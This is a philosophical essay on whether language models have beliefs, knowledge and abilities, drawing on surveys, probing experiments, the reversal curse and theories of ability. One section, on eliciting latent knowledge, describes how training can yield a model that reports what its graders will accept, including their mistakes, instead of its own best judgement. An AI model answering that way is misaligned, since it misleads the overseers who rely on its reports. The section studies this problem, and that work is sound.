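Most of the philosophers who said "no" did not deny that non-human entities can know things. Only 22 per cent of philosophers, and 7 per cent of computer scientists, denied this. At least 32 per cent of philosophers must therefore have said "no" about current language models without ruling out non-human knowledge in general, though some of them may have been undecided about it.

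The virtue definition was the most popular among philosophers, with 62 per cent agreeing, compared with 57 per cent of computer scientists. Justified true belief was equally popular among computer scientists, but only 47 per cent of philosophers agreed with it. Philosophers overwhelmingly rejected the basic-state definition, and 60 per cent rejected the one based on prediction, though Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their questionnaire misled some people. Nobody yet knows how to test a model for intellectual virtue, so the philosophers who favour that definition can't have been relying on such a test when they said that models lack knowledge.

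The survey has limits. The researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts, and 11 per cent of the philosophers is only about six people. Respondents also answered in the era of GPT-4 and Llama-3, which were much less capable than current models, and nobody seems to have repeated the survey since. Newer models might change the minds of those who said "no" because models made too many mistakes, but not of those who think that a language model is the wrong kind of thing to have beliefs.

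### Do language models have beliefs?

Four of the five definitions require belief, so a system without beliefs would fail all four, however accurate its answers. Some cognitive scientists think language models have no beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute that began when Yildirim and Paul credited models with "instrumental knowledge", statistical connections that allow useful predictions without a grounded understanding of concepts. Goddu and colleagues replied that models know nothing, since they have no genuine beliefs, and that saying otherwise is dangerous because people will misjudge what the technology can do. The danger may be real, and it is a reason to describe models carefully, but whether they have beliefs depends on what a belief is, not on that danger.

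According to dispositional theories, to believe something is to tend to behave in certain ways. In Robert Stalnaker's version, someone believes p if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if p and her other beliefs were true. For example, a woman who wants to stay dry and believes it is raining will tend to take an umbrella. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some AI systems already meet this condition. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town where each inhabitant combines a language model (GPT-3.5) with software that keeps a written record of observations, goals and plans. One inhabitant, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, went round the whole town inviting the others, asked them what activities they would like, and included their suggestions in its plans.

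This example is a network with a scaffold. A network alone keeps no such record and only produces text, so it is harder to say what it is disposed to do. Its answers may also change with the wording of the question. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) notes that models can respond to irrelevant features of a prompt. Ward is more inclined to attribute beliefs to systems that pursue coherent goals across many environments. But a model that gives the same answer however the question is worded, and relies on that answer when solving other problems, has at least some of the dispositions of a believer.

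Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing that p also involves dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as, perhaps, feeling surprised to learn that p is false. On his view, a system that behaves like a believer but isn't conscious is a borderline case of belief.

Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs if its behaviour makes sense as that of a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett adds that attributing beliefs must explain the system better than treating it as a mere physical object or artefact, which is why a thermometer has none. It is hard to explain the party in Smallville without mentioning the goal of having one. Millière and Buckner describe a stronger argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, which also applies to chatbots. Cappelen and Dever argue that people constantly and literally describe chatbots as answering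 questions, and that nobody can answer a question without beliefs and intentions, so people are justified in attributing these to chatbots. A sceptic could reply that people learned to recognise answers by talking to other people, and that the same signs may mislead them with chatbots.

On representational theories, a system has a belief when it has an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way and that affects what the system does. The inhabitants of Smallville meet this condition easily, because their software stores English sentences about the town and uses them to choose actions. In a bare network, researchers first have to find the representations. According to Millière and Buckner, a state counts as a representation only if it carries information about something and the system uses that information.

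The clearest example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network's next move changed to one that was legal on the new board. Later research suggests that the network relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than one coherent picture of the game. Othello is also much simpler than the world. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that models can still come to represent the world when companies train them to give factually accurate answers, because this training selects internal states that track the facts.

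Even if models have representations, they may not be stable enough to be beliefs. Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein propose that a belief-like state should be accurate, consistent with other such states, detectable in the same way across subjects, and used by the model. They think current methods can't establish all four. In one of their experiments, software that had learned to pick out a model's representation of truth did worse than chance when they inserted "not" into the statements.

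The case that language models have beliefs is therefore fairly good on interpretationist and behavioural dispositional theories, especially for models with scaffolds, but unsettled on representational theories. Denying that any model has beliefs would require a more demanding theory of belief than most of these.

### Do a model's answers mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, raise a more basic doubt. They argue that a speaker's words have meaning only because of the speaker's intentions, and that language models have no such intentions, so their output has no meaning. On this view, a model that prints "Berlin" hasn't said anything, true or false.

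To support their claim about intentions, they describe a woman called Sita who mistakes a cricket bat in a window for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Her statement still seems false, because she meant the animal. They then extend the point from ambiguous words to all words. They argue that sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves, and that communities attach different meanings to them. A "boot" is part of a car in Britain but only footwear in Canada. On their view, a speaker's intentions determine which conventions she is using. These intentions needn't be conscious or sophisticated. The speaker only needs to have a concept of the thing that leads her to use the word.

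They offer several reasons why models lack even these simple intentions. A model's tokens often don't correspond to meaningful words. The model receives the same string of numbers for "bat" whether the word means the animal or the cricket bat. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the numbers indicates that they stand for language. Finally, they argue that since developers train models to predict tokens, any beliefs models have must be about tokens.

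The point about "bat" holds only for the network's input. Millière and Buckner explain that the numbers for each token start out generic, but the network adjusts them at every layer based on the surrounding words, so it can process "bat" differently in different sentences. They also call it a fallacy to infer that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. This doesn't prove that a model has a concept of bats, but the input and the training objective alone don't rule it out.

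Other philosophers reject the claim that meaning requires intentions of this kind. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen use the example of Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing true about him. She can refer to him because she got the name from people who used it for him, and Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can do the same. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy intends to use the name as others do. If she gave the name to her pet aardvark, her use of it would no longer refer to the mathematician. Jessica Pepp thinks such an intention is unnecessary and that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on a name's reference.

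Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue instead that the meaning of a word is its role in thought, which a model could learn from text. For example, anyone who uses "and" correctly will infer "A" from "A and B". Hattangadi and Schoubye answer that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern without meaning anything, because the pattern expresses "and" only if A and B already stand for propositions.

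Another reply is that a model's output can have meaning in the way a photocopy does. A photocopy of *Silent Spring* inherits its meaning from Rachel Carson, even though the photocopier has no intentions. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald think that a model's output inherits meaning from its training text in a similar way. Hattangadi and Schoubye object that a photocopier reproduces existing text, whereas a model writes new text. They also imagine a community whose sentences look like English but have very different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, they argue, a model trained on them would be identical to one trained on English, so meaning must make no difference to the model. But the patterns probably could not be the same. If "rain" meant sunshine, people would not write that rain had caused a flood unless their world were also very different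 from ours.

The dispute about meaning matters less for knowledge than it might seem. A dog can know where its bowl is without producing any meaningful words, and a photocopier knows nothing even though the pages it produces are meaningful. Hattangadi and Schoubye also claim, as a step in their argument, that models have no beliefs about anything except tokens. That claim would rule out knowledge, but it is open to the objections that Millière and Buckner raise.

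Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn facts from chatbots. They compare a model's output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell a sentence. A reader can pretend that a competent speaker wrote the sentence, interpret it accordingly, and end up with a true belief.

### Is working unaided part of knowledge?

None of the definitions directly supports the objection that needing help disqualifies a model from knowing something. Some of the tests for them involve help. Llama-3 gave its justification after Fierro and colleagues told it to explain step by step, and other researchers have tried to make models more coherent by adding a component that feeds their earlier statements back to them.

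The virtue definition comes closest to requiring independence, because the knower has to reach the truth through her own virtue. If a model gives the right answer after a user corrects it, the virtue may seem to be entirely the user's.

People learn most of what they know from others. A patient who learns her blood group from a nurse knows it, even though the nurse did the test. A virtue theorist can say she knows it because she was right to trust the nurse and would not have trusted just anyone. Intellectually virtuous people also ask for advice and let others check their work, so a definition that excluded beliefs formed with help would exclude some beliefs formed through intellectual virtue.

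The definition excludes only help that leaves the knower's own abilities no part in producing the answer. Suppose a user types the correct total of a sum and the model agrees. If it would have agreed just as readily with a wrong total, its answer is correct only because of the user. But if the user types "check the second step" and the model redoes the arithmetic, the correct total also depends on the model's ability to calculate. On Sosa's version of the theory, the model may then know the total, although it didn't know it before. Zagzebski's version also requires the right motive, whether or not the model had help.

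These definitions therefore don't support the part of premise 1 about knowledge. A sceptic could still appeal to the notion of belief and argue that someone who can produce an answer only after a hint doesn't believe it beforehand. That argument would count against knowledge in some cases of prompted recall, but not in a model that answers correctly as soon as someone asks.

### Knowledge without consciousness or interests

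On most theories, a model wouldn't have to be conscious to know things, though people may resist the idea that it knows things because they think it would. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that if intelligent aliens arrived, we could know that they had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel's theory is an exception, as is the view that a belief is justified only if things consciously seem a certain way to the believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini regard the second view as open to powerful objections.

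It is less clear whether a model that knows things has interests, so that its life can go well or badly. Some philosophers think knowledge, like friendship and achievement, is good for whoever has it. If they are right, and if a system can have interests without being conscious, knowledge could be good for an AI system. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take this possibility seriously for systems like those in Smallville. But on the view that only pleasure and pain matter, a system could know a great deal and have no interests. Knowing things isn't enough to make a system a person either. Ward argues that a person must also understand other minds and be aware of itself.

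Researchers can study what a model believes about its own consciousness without deciding whether it is conscious. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked open models of various sizes more than a hundred questions about consciousness and experience. The models consistently denied being sentient. Kaiser and Enderby then checked the models' internal activity for signs that the models believed otherwise, and found no clear evidence of it. They think no experiment can establish whether a language model is sentient, so they don't conclude that the models are right.

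## Does a model know a fact that it states only when asked in the right way?

Someone with an actor's name on the tip of her tongue may be sure that she knows it. The name may come back when she thinks of his other films, or she may pick it out at once if a friend reads out a list of actors. Studies of such lapses since the 1960s have found that people often predict they will recognise an answer they can't recall. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing. Few people would say that she didn't know the name until it came back.

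Other answers are new to the person who gives them. Suppose someone asks her whether 391 is divisible by 17. She has never considered it, but after a little arithmetic she says that it is. Before the question, she was disposed to form this belief if asked, but she didn't yet hold it. A sceptic who says that someone who needs a prompt doesn't believe the answer beforehand is therefore right about the number but wrong about the actor, because she already had that belief and only had to bring it to mind.

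A prompt can help a language model retrieve a fact it has stored, but it can also give the answer away or make it easier to guess. A right answer shows that the model already knew the fact only if the prompt helped the model retrieve it.

### Fill-in-the-blank tests

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the sentence-completion test that many later studies follow. The test uses one sentence pattern for each relation, such as where someone was born. Given "Dante was born in ___", a model had to rank about 21,000 candidate words, and it scored well if "Florence" came near the top. On a set of general questions, Google's BERT-large ranked the right word in its top ten 57.1 per cent of the time, compared with 63.5 per cent for a system built to extract facts from text.

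The scores depended partly on how the researchers had worded each pattern. Petroni and colleagues therefore argued that their test gave a lower bound on what a model knows, since better wording might bring out more. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that more varied prompts later raised BERT's scores considerably.

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested how much a model's answers depend on wording. It used 328 sentence patterns to express 38 relations, so that a model had to complete both "Homeland originally aired on ___" and "Homeland premiered on ___". BERT-large gave the same answer to both sentences in 61.1 per cent of such pairs. It answered correctly on at least one wording for 65.7 per cent of the facts, but on every wording for only 29.5 per cent.

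BERT-large therefore knew about two thirds of the facts if one correct answer is enough, and under a third if it has to answer every wording correctly. Accepting one correct answer is too generous, because a model with enough attempts will sometimes be right by luck. Elazar and colleagues calculated that a model that always named the most common answer for a relation would be right 23 per cent of the time and perfectly consistent. But requiring a correct answer to every wording is too strict, because a person who got one confusing question wrong would then count as not knowing her own address.

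A model may also fill the gap correctly because two words often occur together. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) tests for this by adding a negation to each sentence or putting a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". According to Elazar and colleagues, such research found that models tended to produce both a fact and its negation. If a model completes "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with the same word, its success on the first is poor evidence that it knows anything about birds.

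Wording now seems to matter much less for newer models, which are far larger than BERT. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions in two wordings, one close to the original Wikipedia text and one more natural. They found no significant difference in performance in 104 comparisons. They compared overall results, so wording could still affect answers about some individual facts.

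### The reversal curse

Reversing a question can affect a model's answer more than rewording it. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed to name Cruise when asked who Pfeiffer's son was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It identified them 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for the child of each parent, it succeeded only 33 per cent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success.

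They drew only tentative conclusions from this because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. It may have included few texts that mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer before her son. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, though Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

In a second experiment, the researchers invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, so that they could control what the model had read about them. They trained GPT-3 on 30 of these facts in 30 wordings each, always with the description before the name. The model then gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time when asked who fitted a description, but was right only 0.1 per cent of the time when asked what a named person had done. When they trained it on other facts with the name first and then supplied the description, it gave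 the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

This is good evidence that a model doesn't know the reverse of a fact it was trained on in only one order. If GPT-3 had merely struggled to recall the name, one would expect at least a slightly raised probability. Models easily reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so GPT-3 didn't lack the logic. The result is odd because "Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" and "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Hawthorne" state the same fact. A person who had learned either would normally be able to answer both questions. On the strict coherence condition, GPT-3 wouldn't know the fact in either direction.

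Training methods explain part of the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, which learns to predict the next token, with GLM, which has a different objective. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80 per cent and Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue that more text alone won't solve the problem, because many facts are rare even on the whole internet. When they trained models on both ordinary text and the same text in reverse, with names kept intact, the models did far better on reversed questions.

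The effect is smaller in newer models. Calderon and colleagues asked models about facts from Wikipedia, both in the order the article states them and in reverse. When asked in the original order, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had stored, compared with 74 per cent in reverse. The gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2 when the model could write out its thinking first.

They also found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the model could choose from a list of answers, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. They conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. This is plausible, but the multiple-choice results don't fully establish it. Suppose the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and the options include Oasis. The model can answer by checking where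 Oasis first played, which is the direct question, so the list may have supplied the name it could not recall.

### Facts that models store but fail to recall

Calderon and colleagues tried to separate what a model has stored from what it can recall. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia article up to the point where the answer would appear, usually about a hundred words, and had it either continue the text or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to pass the same threshold on four questions without the article, two direct and two reversed.

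GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the 2,150 facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent without thinking first. They had the most difficulty with obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least visited fifth. It could recall 84.6 per cent of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3 per cent of the obscure ones. The figures for stored facts may be a little high, because a hundred words of context can help a model to guess, although the researchers selected facts that were hard to guess.

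When models thought before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts they had previously failed to recall, but they still couldn't recall 11 to 12 per cent of all facts. Thinking helped them get right at most 20 per cent of the facts they hadn't stored. The difference would probably be smaller if thinking helped mainly by letting models work out or guess the answer.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking helps models answer simple questions that need no reasoning. They replaced the thinking of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy still rose from 20.6 per cent without thinking to 26.2 per cent on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less, which suggests that the extra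 computation mattered. Accuracy fell again when the filler was very long.

Real thinking helped more than filler because the model recalled related facts on the way to the answer. The researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the benefit. People similarly try to remember an actor's name by recalling his other films. Recalling related facts can also mislead the model, which was more likely to answer wrongly when it had invented a fact along the way.

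These experiments are the best evidence that a model can know a fact and still need the right conditions to state it. "Let me think." contains no information about the answer, so the model must already have had whatever it needed to produce the answer. For a question with no steps to work through, that is most likely the fact itself. This kind of recall doesn't always require a person's help, because a model that thinks before answering reminds itself. So even premise 1, which says that whoever knows something can use it unaided, gives no reason to deny that such a model knew the answer.

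### Hidden knowledge

A model might also have information that no amount of asking brings out. An earlier study by an overlapping group, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, calls this hidden knowledge and offers a way to measure it. Take a question, a list of right and wrong answers, and some method of scoring each answer. Then

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

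so that $K = 1$ means that every right answer beats every wrong one. Some scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of producing the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether it is correct. Another method reads the model's internal states with a probe, which is a simple classifier that researchers train to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model has hidden knowledge if a probe achieves a clearly higher average $K$ than any method based on outputs.

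In one case, the question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine. The list contained two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Google's Gemma 2 ranked three pairs correctly when judged by its probability of producing each answer, and five when asked whether each answer was true. The probe ranked all eight correctly.

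The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They trained the probe on other questions, so it couldn't have learned these answers in training. On average, its $K$ was 40 per cent higher than the best output-based method's. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama, which was comparatively good at judging whether answers were true.

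They also had each model answer every question 1,000 times. For 9 per cent of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but when the researchers added it to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. The share was 7.2 per cent when they counted only the questions where the model also assigned the correct answer a probability below 1 per cent.

These figures may overstate how deeply the knowledge is hidden. The definition requires testing every wording of a question, but the experiment used only one because of the cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest that, in a more suitable context, a model would state some of the facts that seem accessible only through its internal states. Also, $K$ measures only how answers rank against each other. In the Volvo case, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465, which rated it slightly more likely to be wrong than right,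 though much better than the alternatives.

### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A tree's rings carry information about its age, but nobody thinks the tree knows how old it is. Similarly, a probe may find information in a model's internal states that has no effect on what the model does. If so, the finding is better evidence that the probe is useful to researchers than that the model knows the information.

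Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe a case in which the information did reach the output. They asked a very small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, a probe ranked the valid one higher about 96 per cent of the time. The model preferred "YES" to "NO" for both, but its preference was stronger for the valid one about 89 per cent of the time.

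Subtracting one number from the model's preference for "YES" raised its accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82 per cent, mostly through the same kind of shift. In a larger model with 8 billion parameters, the probe did hardly any better than the output scores. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in a model's outputs.

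That conclusion is too strong for the facts in *Inside-Out*. $K$ depends only on which answer scores higher, and a misplaced threshold doesn't change that, so it can't explain the 40 per cent gap. Another of their findings is a bigger problem for *Inside-Out*. When models wrote their own answers instead of choosing "YES" or "NO", a classifier that saw only ten features of the visible text did as well as the probes or better. Some probes may therefore respond to what correct answers tend to look like. Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

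To show that a model uses the information, researchers would have to change the relevant internal state and see whether the answer changes accordingly, as they did with Othello-GPT. *Inside-Out* reports no such test. A model that ranks the right answer highest when asked which answers are true at least recognises it, as a person might recognise an actor's name. If only a probe can pick out the right answer, and the model never gives it in 1,000 attempts, it is too early to say the model knows it.

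Villuri and colleagues also found a case where the model had almost no knowledge to elicit. They described an ant's moves across a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a certain point. On longer paths, the probe ranked a true endpoint above a false one only 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance, and the output scores did slightly worse. The model almost certainly didn't know where the ant was. If it had written out each step and reached the right answer, it would have been like the person who works out that 391 is divisible by 17.

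### Can models tell what they know?

Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) examines whether models can tell what they know, as people usually can when a name is on the tip of their tongue. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers it rates as 80 per cent likely to be right are right. The researchers also trained models to estimate, before proposing an answer, the probability that they could answer a question. The models did this fairly well, but their estimates were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

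The estimates rose when the prompt contained a relevant document or a hint for a math problem. They therefore indicate whether a model can answer with the help in its prompt, and a high estimate doesn't show that the model had already stored the answer.

A model's estimate may also reflect how hard the question is for everyone. An outsider could predict that most models will fail on an obscure songwriter's date of birth. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) controls for this by training classifiers to predict whether a model will answer correctly, one from that model's internal states and another from a different model's states on the same question. The model's own states gave better predictions on factual questions where the models differed, but gave no advantage in mathematics. Models therefore seem to carry some information about which facts they have learned, but a trained classifier was used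 to extract it, and the model itself may make little use of it.

Poor self-assessment wouldn't show that a model lacks knowledge. A nervous student may believe she has forgotten the date of a battle and still write it down correctly because she learned it last year. Many people would say she knew the date. But poor self-assessment makes a model's knowledge less useful, because users can't tell which answers to trust and the model can't tell when it should think for longer.

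### Can training make a model report what it knows?

Training models to say what they believe might remove the need to search for the right question. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" facts are those that the person asking can't observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a large class of training methods can't guarantee success.

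They distinguish honesty from truthfulness. An answer is truthful if it is true. It is honest if it is the one the model itself considers most probable, that is, if it has the highest value of

$$P_{\text{model}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{what the model observes})$$

Suppose a company trains a model to judge whether computer code is correct, and an engineer marks its answers. The model could learn to report its own best judgement, or it could learn to predict what the engineer will say. As long as the engineer is right, both strategies earn full marks. They give different answers only when the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

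Friedl and colleagues prove two results about such cases. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, a model that is good enough at earning marks will learn to predict the engineer, including the mistakes. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a model that predicts the engineer, and no one can tell from the marks whether it has.

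The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty, but doesn't show that dishonest models are likely. It assumes that training depends only on the model's behaviour and doesn't favour any one of the models that perform equally well. Real training methods may favour one strategy over the other, for instance because it is simpler. The proofs also assume that the model performs as well as possible in every situation it trains on, that it divides up the world the same way its trainers do, and that the questions are unambiguous.

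The argument assumes that the model has beliefs, so it can't support the claim that models know nothing. But it does make a model's answers weaker evidence of what it knows. If a model answers correctly only after someone improves the question, it may have recalled the fact, or it may have become better at predicting what the questioner will accept. The true answer and the accepted one are nearly always the same for the capital of France, but they may differ where people commonly hold a false belief.

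Friedl and colleagues leave open whether developers could do better by using a model's internal states as well as its behaviour. That would require probes that identify what the model itself believes, and existing probes have not been shown to do this.

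## Can something have an ability that it cannot exercise unaided?

Premise 1 of the sceptical argument covers abilities as well as knowledge, so it implies that nobody has an ability that she needs help to use. But most people would still say that a trained tennis player is able to serve when she is miles from the nearest court and has no racquet or ball. She can't serve until someone brings her the equipment, but she hasn't forgotten how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes her as having the general ability to serve but not the specific ability. A player who stands at the service line with a racquet and ball has both.

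The word "can" may refer to either kind of ability, or to neither. *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) builds on J. L. Austin's remark that "he can" may mean that someone has an ability, an opportunity, or both. For instance, a British citizen can apply for a British passport even if he is very bad at filling in forms.

A language model waiting for a request is like the player without a racquet, and so is a model that can write a program but has no computer to run it on. Neither case shows that the model lacks a general ability. The sceptic could save premise 1 by restricting it to say that whoever has an ability can use it without *further* help once she has the opportunity. The dispute is then about what counts as an opportunity. Handing the player a racquet gives her one. A coach who grips her arm and swings it does much more than that, and the prompt "check the second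 step" falls somewhere in between.

### Local, narrow and simple abilities

Some general abilities can be exercised in more circumstances than others. Kittle imagines a man called Marvin who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to one particular song, which he knows beat by beat and uses to imagine a building where he can place the cards. Margot can do the same with any music. Neither can do it in silence, but both keep the ability when no music is playing, so both abilities are general. Marvin's is much more local than Margot's, which is more global because she can exercise it in more circumstances.

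A model that solves a problem only when the request is worded a certain way is like Marvin. It has the ability, though anyone who relies on it should know that it depends on the wording. The comparison works because Marvin's song contains no information about the cards. If the singer recited the pack in the right order, Marvin's success would not be evidence that he remembered it.

Kadri Vihvelin draws a different distinction, between narrow abilities, which depend only on what someone is like internally, and wide abilities, which also depend on their surroundings. Two copies of a network with identical weights therefore have the same narrow abilities, even if one runs alone and the other works with a mathematician. If only the second copy produces correct proofs, producing them is at best a wide ability. But both copies have the narrow ability to finish a proof when given the mathematician's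 hints, because what the network does with a given input depends on its weights.

Wide abilities, which depend partly on a person's surroundings, are not lesser abilities. Kittle quotes a man who says his wife, who has almost lost the use of her hands, is "able to write" by touching a sensitive keyboard with a wand. She chooses the words, even though she depends on the keyboard to write them.

Alfred Mele distinguishes simple from intentional abilities. In the simple sense, people are able to do whatever they do, so anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six. An intentional ability requires some control over the result. Suppose a model writes fifty proofs and a mathematician picks out the only correct one. In the simple sense, the model was able to write a correct proof. But if its attempts were little better than guesses, the mathematician had most of the control over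 the result. Philosophers disagree about how much control an intentional ability requires, and there may be no sharp line between the two kinds.

Someone who says a model can't do a task without help may therefore be denying it a narrow, global or intentional ability while accepting that it has a wide, local or simple one.

### What would happen if it tried?

These distinctions sort abilities into kinds but don't explain what an ability is. The best-known explanation goes back to David Hume and G. E. Moore, and philosophers call it the conditional analysis:

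> S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

This analysis doesn't require S to succeed alone. If S would have a helper when she tried, what she would achieve with that helper counts. But nearly all philosophers now think the analysis is wrong, for two reasons.

Someone can have an ability and fail when she tries to use it. In Austin's example, a good golfer misses an easy putt. He tried and failed, so the analysis implies that he couldn't sink it. A defender might reply that the analysis is only about specific abilities, and that the golfer lacked the specific ability on that occasion. Vetter and Jaster (2017) point out in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that this reply implies that nobody ever fails at something she is specifically able to do. For example, it implies that if you try to pick up a coin and it slips, you were unable to pick it up.

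The analysis also implies that some people have abilities they lack. Keith Lehrer imagines someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would succeed if he tried to take one, but he can't bring himself to try. In Peter van Inwagen's example, Betty is in a coma and so can't try to raise her arm. She still satisfies the analysis, because she would have to be awake to try, and if she tried, she would raise it.

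Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues revised the analysis in 2017. On their version, S can do A if some action is "practically available" to S and S would do A by trying to do that action. Neither touching the sweet nor anything that would lead to it is practically available to Lehrer's man. The Stanford Encyclopedia's objection is that calling an action "practically available" seems to be another way of saying that S is able to do it, and ability is what the analysis was supposed to explain. The revision also has to be applied carefully where help is involved. If a woman who knows nothing about boilers phones a plumber, the plumber repairs the boiler, so she is able to get it repaired but not to repair it herself.

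### Abilities as dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile, for example, if it tends to break when struck. It can have this tendency even if striking it wouldn't break it. A fragile glass stuffed with packaging wouldn't break if struck, because the packaging "masks" its fragility without removing it. A glass that would turn into steel just before the blow wouldn't break either, though it is fragile now.

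Simple conditionals fail for dispositions too, so Vihvelin, Michael Smith and Michael Fara concluded that the old analysis of ability was nearly right and needed only a better account of dispositions. In Fara's version, someone has the ability to do A in circumstances C if and only if she is disposed to do A when she tries to in those circumstances. A gust of wind masks the golfer's ability just as packaging masks fragility. A confusing prompt could likewise mask a model's ability, and a clearer prompt would remove the obstacle without adding any ability.

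The circumstances in Fara's account can include help from someone else. A model may have the ability to correct its arithmetic when someone points out the faulty step, but not otherwise.

Betty is still a problem for this view. She seems to have the disposition to raise her arm when she tries, but she can't raise it. Fara replies that nothing has a disposition to respond to a condition that it cannot be in. By that reasoning, a rubber ball nailed to a wall isn't disposed to bounce when dropped. Randolph Clarke finds this implausible, since nailing a ball to a wall doesn't make the rubber less bouncy. Vihvelin says that an ability may be a bundle of dispositions, and that Betty lacks some of them, such as the disposition to form an intention based on her desires. Vetter and Jaster answer by imagining a coma that leaves all of these mechanisms intact but prevents Betty from having any thoughts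 that would trigger them. They say that in this coma Betty cannot add 279 and 315 in her head, at least in one important sense of "can". To have an ability in that sense, she must be able to initiate the action.

This may be the best support in the literature for the sceptic. A network between requests is in a similar position, though it is easier to start than Betty. A sleeping pianist can't begin to play until something wakes her, but she still has the ability to play. A network with a timer in its scaffold may even meet the requirement.

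Many abilities don't meet the requirement, because people can exercise them without deciding to. Vetter gives examples in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* A cyclist who nearly slips on a wet road makes a series of skilled movements before she has time to choose them. Someone trying to ignore the advertisements in a street may read them despite herself. The advertisements trigger her ability to read, much as a prompt triggers a model, and we would still say that she can read.

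Vetter and Jaster also object that dispositions require more reliability than some abilities do. Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, but he isn't disposed to do it when he tries, because he nearly always fails. An innovative artist may produce something original only once or twice in a lifetime. A model that solves a hard research problem on one attempt in thirty could therefore still have the ability to solve such problems, as long as its success wasn't luck.

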